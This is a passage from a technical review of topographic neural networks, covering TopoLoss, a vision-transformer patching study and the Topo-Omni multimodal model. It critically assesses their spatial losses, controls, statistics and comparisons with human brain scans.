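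The other four contrasts produced weak patches. Three tested grammar, for example by comparing "the authors are" with "the authors is", and one compared plausible with implausible statements, such as "a sunflower has yellow petals" and "a peanut has yellow petals". The sentences in each pair were nearly identical, so one would expect smaller effects. These tests do not show that grammar influences the layout less than meaning does.

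The researchers also trained classifiers to identify the kind of sentence from the activations. In one grammar test, accuracy was about 18 percent, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. They attribute this to overfitting. The way they split the data may explain why the errors were so systematic. If one sentence of a near-identical pair was in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier would tend to give the second sentence the first one's label, which would be wrong.

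The classifiers did about equally well on the ordinary single-head model, which had no patches. Binhuraib and colleagues conclude that both models contain the information but arrange it differently. They also found that the Topoformer's average activity was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence. A patch for living things therefore marks small differences within a pattern of activity that most sentences share, and its units are not active only for animals.

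The researchers compared Topoformer with the brain using fMRI scans of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. They used 80 percent of the sentences to find weighted combinations of voxels and of model units that rose and fell together, then checked whether the match held for the rest. It generally did for the first two combinations, and both formed smooth patterns on the cortex and on the model's grids. The match was much weaker for brain areas that control movement, and it was not significant for an untrained Topoformer.

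These controls show that the match is related to language but does not depend on topography, since the ordinary model matched the brain about as well. As Binhuraib and colleagues explain, the method uses no information about positions, so the grid only makes the matching combinations easier to see.

### A smooth map without a verb and noun division

Binhuraib and colleagues found that in every layer of the Topoformer, units close together on the grid tend to respond more similarly than distant ones. But when Rathi and colleagues gave the Topoformer the same verbs and nouns they gave TopoLM, few of its units had a statistically significant preference for either, and those few did not form clear clusters.

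So a smooth layout does not guarantee that a network separates any particular pair of categories. A high Moran's I would not guarantee it either, because if neighboring units have similar activations, even weak and unreliable preferences will vary smoothly across the grid. The random divisions suggested for TopoLM would test for this effect in the Topoformer too.

Because so few of the Topoformer's preferences were significant, Rathi and colleagues compared the two models with a version of Moran's I limited to "islands" of units with significant preferences. TopoLM scored 0.52 and the Topoformer −0.51. The negative score seems to mean that opposite preferences alternate, but it could also result from very small islands. In an island of three units that all touch one another, Moran's I is always −0.5 unless all three values are identical, because their deviations from the average add up to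 zero.

Although the Topoformer lacks verb and noun clusters, Rathi and colleagues found some clusters in it when they compared its responses to sentences with its responses to made-up words, and Binhuraib and colleagues found strong patches for living things and concrete meanings. TopoLM and the Topoformer also differ in their training task, training text and number of attention heads, so the comparison cannot show whether a spatial loss is better than local connections at producing verb and noun clusters.

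## TopoNets, and a causal test of spatial training in a vision transformer

TopoLM's spatial loss compares activations, so calculating it requires running text through the model. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) introduced TopoLoss, which needs only the weights. They used it to train several image classifiers and two small language models, GPT-Neo-125M and NanoGPT. They argue that arranging a network's units after training leaves its representations unchanged, while training with a spatial loss changes them and makes the network more efficient.

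### Comparing a layer's weights with a blurred copy

TopoLoss arranges a layer's units on a grid that is as close to square as possible, with each position holding one unit's incoming weights. In the language models, the units are the hidden feed-forward neurons, which TopoLM left off its grids. GPT-Neo-125M has 3,072 of these neurons in each layer, which fill a 48 by 64 grid, and each neuron has 768 incoming weights. The grid is therefore a stack of 768 maps, each showing the weights from one input to every neuron.

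The program blurs each map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and then enlarging it again. The loss is

L_topo = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Cᵢ · Cᵢ′) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖Cᵢ′‖)

Here Cᵢ is one map written as a list of numbers, Cᵢ′ is its blurred copy, and N is the number of maps. The fraction is the cosine between the two lists, so the loss approaches −1 when blurring hardly changes the maps.

Suppose a map has a single row of weights, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3, and blurring replaces each group of three with its average. The blurred copy is 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.93. If the same weights are in the order 3, −1, 1, −2, 2, −3, the blurred copy is 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, and the cosine similarity falls to 0.46.

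The training objective is the ordinary loss plus τ times L_topo, and Deb and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.5 to 50. The idea for TopoLoss came from synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain loses its surplus connections, but it removes no weights.

### What a post-hoc layout cannot change

The first half of the argument follows from permutation symmetry and also applies to self-organizing maps (SOMs). Truong and Hasson (2025) note in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity* that a SOM projects existing representations onto a surface without learning new features.

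To show that joint training does change representations, Deb and colleagues measured *effective dimensionality*:

ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. If four units vary independently, each with variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and ED is 16/4 = 4. If the units form two independent pairs of identical units, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and ED is 16/8 = 2. Reordering the units does not change the eigenvalues, so no post-hoc layout can change ED.

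TopoNets with smoother maps had lower ED. Deb and colleagues measured smoothness by plotting the correlation between units against their distance on the grid and subtracting the lowest value from the highest. The correlation between smoothness and ED was −0.85 for the vision models and −0.96 for the language models.

Lower dimensionality could also mean that the spatial loss had made the models worse. Deb and colleagues compared ED with the models' task scores and found no significant correlation in vision (0.64, p = 0.06) or language (0.37, p = 0.41). They conclude that topography, not performance, explains the drop in ED. That conclusion is too strong for vision, where the correlation was sizable and narrowly missed significance with only about nine models.

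The link between smoothness and ED is also less surprising than it looks. If n units all have the same variance, the formula becomes

ED = n² / Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ²

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between units i and j. A loss that makes neighbors alike raises some of these correlations, so ED has to fall unless others shrink enough to compensate. In the example of four units, a correlation of 0.8 within each pair lowers ED from 4 to 2.4. Smoothness is calculated from the same kind of correlations, so the two measures are not independent.

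A weak spatial loss may not lower ED. In GPT-Neo-125M, ED was higher at τ = 1 than in the ordinary model, and fell only from τ = 5 onward. Truong and Hasson found a similar rise at their weakest setting in small image classifiers, with ten training runs per setting.

Murty's laboratory later applied TopoLoss to sound recognition in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models* (Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues, 2025). Explaining 80 percent of the variance in one layer's activations required 26 components in the ordinary network and 20 in the network trained at τ = 25. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on environmental sounds and rose by about the same amount on spoken commands.

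These results support the claim that joint training changes what a network represents, but they don't establish whether the change is an improvement. Truong and Hasson point out that machine learning researchers often try to make units less correlated, because redundant units leave less room for different features.

### Pruning weights and merging neighbors

Deb and colleagues tested efficiency in two ways. The first was pruning, which sets a layer's smallest weights to zero. They pruned up to 80 percent of the weights in two sizes of image classifier and in GPT-Neo-125M, and the TopoNets lost less performance than the ordinary models. The order of the units doesn't affect which weights are smallest, so a post-hoc layout could not have produced this advantage.

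The second test, *downsampling*, uses the grid directly by shrinking the sheet of weights, calculating the smaller layer's outputs, and stretching them back over the original grid. Removing 80 percent of a layer's weights this way leaves about one set of incoming weights for every five neurons. Removing these weights made GPT-Neo-125M only 19 percent smaller, from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million, because the other layers stayed intact. TopoNets with a strong spatial loss largely kept their performance. Among the NanoGPT models, the one with τ = 50 likewise did much better after downsampling than the ordinary model or those with weaker losses.

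However, the comparison with ordinary models is unfair because their neurons fill the grid in index order, so downsampling averages the weights of unrelated neurons. A fairer control would first rearrange an ordinary model's neurons to put similar ones next to each other, so that downsampling merged similar neurons. Deb and colleagues did not report this control, so their results do not show how much of the advantage requires joint training.

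### What TopoLoss costs

Deb and colleagues say that TopoLoss adds topography without significantly sacrificing performance. How much accuracy falls depends on how strong the loss is and where it is applied. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, accuracy fell by 3 percent with the loss in eight places and by 7 percent with it in every eligible layer. TDANN, an earlier topographic vision model, lost 5 or 6 percent compared with its own control. At a loss strength of τ = 50, the TopoNet lost 25 percent, less than the 41 percent lost by LLCNN-G, another earlier topographic network.

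The language models lost less performance. On BLiMP, the grammar test on which TopoLM fell behind its control, GPT-Neo-125M did about as well with TopoLoss as without it, while NanoGPT did slightly worse with it. NanoGPT's gap did not appear to grow as its training text increased from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens.

The evidence that TopoNets are more brain-like is mixed. They predicted recorded brain activity better than TDANN in all four visual areas tested, but the ordinary ResNet-18 is a more direct control. The TopoNet with τ = 10 scored higher than the ResNet-18 in area V4 (0.29 versus 0.23) but slightly lower in the inferior temporal cortex (0.57 versus 0.60), which contains the brain's face patches.

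### Neurons with short and long windows

Some brain recordings suggest that groups of neurons in the language areas differ in how much preceding text affects them. Deb and colleagues looked for similar groups in GPT-Neo-125M. They used an existing method that swaps words in the input and measures how much each neuron's response changes, depending on how far back the swapped word is. They described the decline with distance Δ as a mixture of two curves:

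θ(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The first term is a power law, the second is an exponential, and c sets the balance between them. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the two curves are similar one token back, at 0.50 and 0.61. Nine tokens back, the power law is at 0.10 and the exponential is at 0.01. Neurons that follow the power law therefore respond to a longer stretch of text.

Early layers mostly had short, exponential windows, and middle layers had longer, power-law ones. Researchers had already found this pattern in ordinary language models, so it does not depend on the spatial loss. TopoLoss added clustering within layers. Some patches had short windows, others had long ones, and a third kind fitted neither curve.

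Smoothness alone could produce these clusters, as with the verb and noun patches in TopoLM, because neighbors with similar incoming weights respond similarly. Deb and colleagues did not ablate the clusters, so the maps do not show whether the model uses neurons with similar windows as a group.

### Patching 16 units in a vision transformer

In the workshop paper *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) intervened on groups of units. They trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, to sort photographs into 100 classes. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They trained three networks at each of three strengths of spatial loss.

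Their loss is

L = L_class + α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, wᵢ and wⱼ are the incoming weights of two adjacent units, and the sum runs over all adjacent pairs. Ranka and colleagues call the penalty TopoLoss and credit *TopoNets* to Khosla and others, but Deb, Deb and Murty wrote that paper and their loss is different. Halving all the weights would cut this penalty to a quarter, but it would not change a loss based on cosines. The results are therefore evidence about a related method, not about TopoNets themselves.

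Ranka and colleagues also used different units, applying the penalty to the 384 outputs of each attention block, arranged on a 16 by 24 grid. Like the units in TopoLM, these are coordinates the block adds to the residual stream, not hidden feed-forward neurons.

For the causal test, they picked 20 classes and found the 16 units that each class activated most. They then used *activation patching*, running an image from another class through the network but replacing the activations of these 16 units with their values for an image of the chosen class. They measured the absolute change in an output score and divided it by the change from patching 16 random units. In one network, patching the chosen units changed the score by 1.28 and patching random units changed it by 0.34, a ratio of 3.8.

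| Spatial loss (α) | Causal ratio | Average distance between the 16 units | Single-unit selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

Selectivity here is based on the entropy of a unit's activity across the 100 classes. It is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. A unit that responded equally to 34 classes and not to the rest would score 0.234. The spatial loss left this score almost unchanged, and Ranka and colleagues found no clear change in the selectivity of SAE features either. They conclude that the loss concentrates causal influence in local groups of units without making individual units easier to interpret.

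### Chosen by activation, not by position

The causal ratio does not support the word "local", because the test never uses the units' positions. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by how active they were, so shuffling the trained units across the grid would change neither the selection nor the ratio of 2.79.

They recognized the problem and checked whether the chosen units were close together. With the strong loss, the average distance between them was 6.1 percent smaller than in the control, a statistically significant difference, but the units were still scattered over most of the grid. They averaged 9.95 grid steps apart, compared with 10.62 for random sets of 16 and 2.14 for a solid 4 by 4 block. That is only 8 percent of the way from a random arrangement to a block.

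The weaker loss raised the causal ratio from 1.68 to 2.27, more than half of the total increase, but the distance between units fell by only 0.7 percent, which was not significant (p = 0.66). Ranka and colleagues say that the two results follow the same threshold pattern, but in their data the ratio rises clearly at the weaker loss, where there is no detectable concentration.

A penalty on differences between neighboring weights can produce clearer spatial groups than this. Truong and Hasson used a similar penalty on a grid of 121 units, and units with correlated activations ended up much closer together than in randomly arranged controls. When they instead penalized differences between neighbors' activations, training mostly produced pairs of nearly identical units, and the maps were not smooth.

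The higher causal ratio could have other explanations. Units that respond strongly to a class will usually change more when patched than random units do, which is probably why the ratio was already 1.68 without a spatial loss. Training with the loss may have widened this gap. It may also have made the units' effects add up instead of canceling. If 16 units each change a score by 0.1, the total change is 1.6 when all the changes have the same sign, but typically about 0.4 when the signs are random. Comparing the chosen units with others whose activations changed by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

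Ranka and colleagues also call the groups "causally sufficient", but a larger change in a score does not show that 16 units are enough to make the network recognize the class.

### Sixty results from three networks

The reported p-value for the causal ratio, below 0.0001, overstates the evidence. It is based on 60 results per setting (20 classes in each of three networks), and results from the same network are not independent because they share its weights. With one average per network, the difference between the strong loss and the control had a p-value of 0.082. The increase may well be real, since three networks are too few for a sensitive test and all three had average ratios above 2.5 with the strong loss.

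Ranka and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer with four layers, with one network per setting. Its ratio rose from 1.19 without the loss to 1.42 at α = 0.1, but fell to 1.12 at α = 1.0. This network differed from ViT-S in depth, width and training time, so the reason is unclear.

Other measurements show more directly that the strong loss changed ViT-S. The number of principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance fell from 167 to 142, in line with the lower dimensionality of TopoNets. The average number of active SAE features per token also fell, from 1,274 to 1,134. Ranka and colleagues are cautious about the second result because differences in accuracy between the networks could explain much of it. The feature counts are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the SAE, which should keep only 32 features active at a time.

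To test whether neighborhoods matter, researchers would have to choose units by position. They could patch a block of 16 adjacent units and compare the effect with that of patching 16 scattered units in the same network whose activations change by the same amount. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes a position-based intervention in a topographic vision model. The researchers simulated electrical stimulation at chosen map coordinates and reconstructed images to show how it might alter the model's visual representation.

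Ranka and colleagues left another useful control, a post-hoc SOM, for future work. It could rearrange the units of the ordinary ViT-S so that those responding to the same class are side by side, without changing any weights. The 16 units might then be closer together than in the spatially trained network, but their causal ratio would still be 1.68.

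## Topo-Omni: a spatial layout added to a pretrained model

TopoLM learned to predict text and to arrange its units at the same time. The research group behind TopoLM later added a spatial layout to a pretrained model. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to create Topo-Omni. The base model takes in text, images, audio and video and produces text and speech, according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). It has a vision encoder and an audio encoder, each with 32 layers, and a 36-layer language model that combines their outputs with text and writes the answer.

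The vision, audio and language parts share one flat sheet. Each layer fills a rectangle, and the rectangles of successive layers lie end to end in a strip, so a patch in one layer can border a patch in the next. TopoLM's separate grids ruled this out. The vision and audio strips are side by side, with the language strip above them. Position along a strip reflects depth in the network, but the researchers chose where to put the strips, so the distance between a face region and a speech region mostly reflects that choice.

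### Onto the sheet and back

After every layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by a square matrix W to get the values on the sheet, then converts them back:

s = W a,  a′ = W⁺ s

Here a is the layer's output, s holds the values of the sheet units, and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, which exactly undoes W if W is invertible. The next layer receives a′.

At the start of fine-tuning, W is the identity matrix plus random numbers of about 0.001, so each sheet unit is almost the same as one residual-stream coordinate. With 2,000 equally active coordinates, the others would together change a unit by only about 4.5 percent. Training then changes W so that the units become learned mixtures of coordinates, which means a region in Topo-Omni is a group of these mixtures rather than of the original model's neurons.

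Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and W adds half of each to the other. The two resulting sheet units have a correlation of 0.8. A token with the values (2, 4), for example, becomes (4, 5) on the sheet. W⁺ turns (4, 5) back into (2, 4), so the next layer receives the same input as it would without the sheet.

The same is true of any invertible W. Training can make the sheet smoother by changing W alone, without changing what the rest of the network computes. A layout produced entirely this way would resemble a post-hoc layout, except that it would create new units instead of moving existing ones. Fine-tuning can also change the model's other weights. Freezing those weights and training only the projections would show how much of the layout depends on changing them.

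### Learning from the model's own captions

The spatial loss is TopoLM's, with small changes. The researchers averaged each unit's activity over two-second windows of video, to match the timing of their brain scans, and computed correlations between units across these windows. At each training step they sampled 100 neighborhoods from the whole sheet. A neighborhood can include units from two layers, or from both the vision and language parts of the sheet.

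A second loss kept the model from forgetting its abilities. The researchers showed the original Qwen model 4,364 videos and asked questions such as "What is shown in this video?" They then trained Topo-Omni to reproduce its answers. This is *self-distillation*, because the model learns from its own earlier version. The full objective is

L = L_task + 20 L_spatial

The task loss therefore keeps the model's behavior close to the original while the spatial loss rearranges the sheet. Neither loss uses brain data or category labels.

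### Regions for faces, speech and false beliefs

To find regions, the researchers used *localizers*, pairs of conditions that neuroscientists contrast to find brain areas with a particular preference. Most came from a brain-scanning study with public data for six people. In the vision encoder, the researchers found clusters for faces, scenes, objects and written words. They compared each cluster's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus with those of the matching brain area. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 and averaged 0.75, but only those for faces and objects were statistically significant.

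Part of this match is automatic, because a face localizer selects units that respond to faces in both the model and the brain. If two profiles of ten values shared a peak five standard deviations above the other values, and those other values were unrelated, the profiles would still have a correlation of about 0.7.

The audio encoder had one cluster for human voices and another for speech. The speech cluster's profile correlated at 0.69 with that of the human speech area. The cluster responded less to "quilted" speech, which keeps the sound energy of a recording but destroys its linguistic structure. That contrast also defines the human area, so the drop is not an independent finding.

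In the language model, the researchers used written text. They reported the strength of each preference as d′, the selectivity measure that Doshi and Konkle used. The last column of this table translates d′ into the probability that a random item from the preferred condition produces the higher response, assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread:

| Region | Contrast | d′ | Preferred item wins |
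|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences vs. nonwords | 1.39 | 84% |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic vs. stories | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs vs. false photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

*Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what others think. Its localizer compares stories about a person's outdated belief with stories about an outdated photograph. The preference for beliefs was barely above chance, and no unit passed the 0.001 significance threshold used for the other clustering maps, so the researchers relaxed it to 0.05. The vision encoder's body region was almost as weak, with a d′ of 0.21. It responded to faces about as strongly as to bodies, and its profile did not significantly match that of the human brain's body area.

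### Maps of the visual field and of pitch

The researchers also looked for maps like those in early sensory cortex. They showed the model patterned wedges and rings on a gray background and recorded which position in the image made each unit respond most. The units' preferred angle and distance from the center both varied smoothly across the sheet. The researchers also played pure tones from 100 to 7,000 hertz, and neighboring audio units tended to prefer similar frequencies.

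Topo-Omni's pitch map lacks the single low-to-high gradient that runs along a landmark in the human auditory cortex. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's sheet has no hemispheres or folds, does not reproduce the relative positions of human brain areas, and has one face region where the brain has several.

Blurring also makes these maps hard to judge by eye. To imitate brain scans, the researchers smoothed the activations with a bell curve four grid steps wide at half its height, twice the width used for TopoLM. Smoothing random noise this much would produce a correlation of about 0.92 between adjacent units. For the main pictures of the sheet, they used a width of eight steps, which would raise the correlation to 0.98. As with TopoLM, the maps need to be compared with an equally blurred control.

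### The same backbone without the spatial loss

The most informative comparison is with a control model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same videos and captions, but without the spatial loss. They tested both models on responses to localizers, on brain scans of eight people looking at photographs, and on OmniBench, whose questions require combining an image, a sound and text.

| Measure | Topo-Omni | Control |
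|---|---|---|
| Average match with human response profiles (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Prediction of activity in a human face area | 0.742 | 0.740 |
| Prediction of activity in a human scene area | 0.821 | 0.820 |
| OmniBench accuracy | 43.78% | 43.70% |
| Separate islands of voice-selective units | 79 | 418 |

Topo-Omni and the control had similar numbers of selective units, with similarly strong selectivity. They also predicted brain activity about equally well, differing significantly in only one of 12 visual areas. In that area, which responds to written words, the control was slightly better (0.597 compared with 0.593). On OmniBench, Topo-Omni answered one more question correctly than the control, out of 1,142.

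The selective units formed large clusters in Topo-Omni but were scattered in the control. The island counts in the table, which are derived from the degrees of freedom in the researchers' statistical tests, show the same contrast. The researchers point out that the control's small islands arose mainly from the blurring. Topo-Omni also scored higher for every localizer on the island version of Moran's I, which measures smoothness within patches of significant units.

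The spatial loss created the regions but not the selectivity, so a model can have face-selective units, and match the brain's responses to faces, without having a face region.

However, the control's face-selective units were almost bound to look scattered, because its sheet units are the residual-stream coordinates in an arbitrary order. A self-organizing map could gather the same face-selective coordinates into a patch without changing the model. Their scatter is therefore not evidence that the control processes faces in a more distributed way than Topo-Omni does.

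Topo-Omni showed no measurable drop in performance, but this doesn't show that a network can reorganize its own computation without getting worse. The projections can absorb much of the rearrangement, and W⁺ can undo it before the next layer. In TopoLM, the weights that predicted text also had to satisfy the spatial loss, so text prediction got worse.

Topo-Omni's advantage in clustering was much smaller for language, arithmetic and theory of mind. The researchers say this is because they trained the sheet on video and sound but tested these regions with text. That is plausible, and they could check it by playing the model spoken versions of the same stories. Another possibility is that the preferences are weaker, at least for theory of mind, though this would not explain the small advantage for language.

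### Turning a face region up and down

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues then changed the activity of selected units and tested what the model reported seeing. For each category they computed a vector

v = average activity on that category − average activity on the others

and added a multiple of it to the chosen units. A positive multiple drives the units toward their usual response to faces, for example. A negative one suppresses that response. Subtracting v once would give these units the same average activity on faces as they normally have on other pictures.

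When the researchers drove 15 percent of the face-selective units, the model reported a face for nearly every picture. Driving the body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the top 10 percent of face-selective units in the vision encoder reduced face identification to almost zero, while the model still recognized most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for the other categories left face identification almost intact.

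This is good evidence that the chosen units matter specifically for faces. General damage to the network would have affected other categories too, and suppressing a similar share of units with a different preference did not harm face recognition. The evidence is also more direct than what Ranka and colleagues found with their vision transformer, because they measured changes in an output score instead of what the network recognized.

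The suppression experiment is weaker evidence that the location of the units matters. The researchers chose which units to suppress by ranking their selectivity, so position played little or no part. They did not suppress equally selective units scattered across the sheet, or repeat the experiment in the control model, which has comparable face units but no face region. If suppressing those units had the same effect, the compact layout would make no difference to the result.

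This kind of intervention does not require a layout. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues had already used a localizer to find and ablate language-selective units in ordinary language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises the objection that the damage could come from a few outlier neurons rather than a language network. That objection applies less to Topo-Omni's face experiment because its effects were so specific.

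AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues argue that topography makes the targets compact enough to treat as coherent units, as in brain stimulation. This helps when the model stands in for a brain, because an electrode affects whatever tissue surrounds it, but a program can change any set of units, wherever they are.

Suppressing one sheet unit can also change several of the model's own coordinates instead of silencing just one. In the earlier example, setting the first sheet unit to 0 changes the sheet from (4, 5) to (0, 5), and W⁺ then returns model coordinates of about (−3.3, 6.7) instead of (2, 4).

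### The untested regions for reasoning

The Topo-Omni researchers describe the language, arithmetic and theory-of-mind networks as spatially distinct. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out that the Topo-Omni study did not test how far its sets of reasoning units overlap or whether they have a causal role.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) gives a specific reason for doubt. The researchers applied theory-of-mind and arithmetic localizers to 16 ordinary models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the 1 percent of units with the strongest preference and tested the models on the corresponding tasks. Performance did not fall significantly more than when they removed random units or the least responsive ones. Removing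 the arithmetic units even hurt theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

Their arithmetic localizer compared hard sums with easy ones, while Topo-Omni's compared arithmetic with stories, so the results may not carry over. Still, they show that a unit can respond to a contrast without being important for the ability the contrast is supposed to isolate, and grouping such units into a patch would not make them more important.

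### Animals and landscapes in the prefrontal cortex

Finally, the researchers used Topo-Omni to suggest brain networks that nobody had described. They cut the videos from another brain-scanning study into two-second segments. A separate model turned each segment into a vector representing its meaning, and a clustering program arranged the segments in a tree, with similar ones on nearby branches. The researchers used Topo-Omni to help decide where to split the tree. For each candidate group of segments, they computed a t-value for every sheet unit, comparing its activity on that group with its activity on all other segments. The group's score was the median of these t-values.

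They then checked the resulting groups against scans of 83 people who had watched the videos. One group, of faces in interview-like settings, tested the method. It activated part of the lower temporal lobe, though not exactly in the best-known face area. Two other groups, one of animals and one of natural landscapes, produced significant activity in the prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right side. The researchers consider both networks new.

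This prediction did not need the layout. A median does not depend on where the units are, so shuffling the sheet would leave every score unchanged. The method is also not well suited to finding compact regions, because the median rises when a large share of the sheet responds. If 1 percent of the units responded strongly to animals and the rest had t-values scattered evenly around zero, the median would hardly move. The researchers note that a version of Topo-Omni without topography could serve the same purpose. The prefrontal location came from the human scans, since the sheet has no counterpart to the prefrontal cortex.

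The human result is also narrower than the networks' names imply. All 135 animal segments came from one video, labeled "planetearth", and all 105 landscape segments came from another, labeled "mountainbike", so each test compared a few minutes of one video with the other material. The videos may also have differed in music, narration, camera movement or mood. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues say that confirming the networks will require new stimuli, new participants and experiments that intervene on the brain areas. A good first step would be to test animals and landscapes from many videos.
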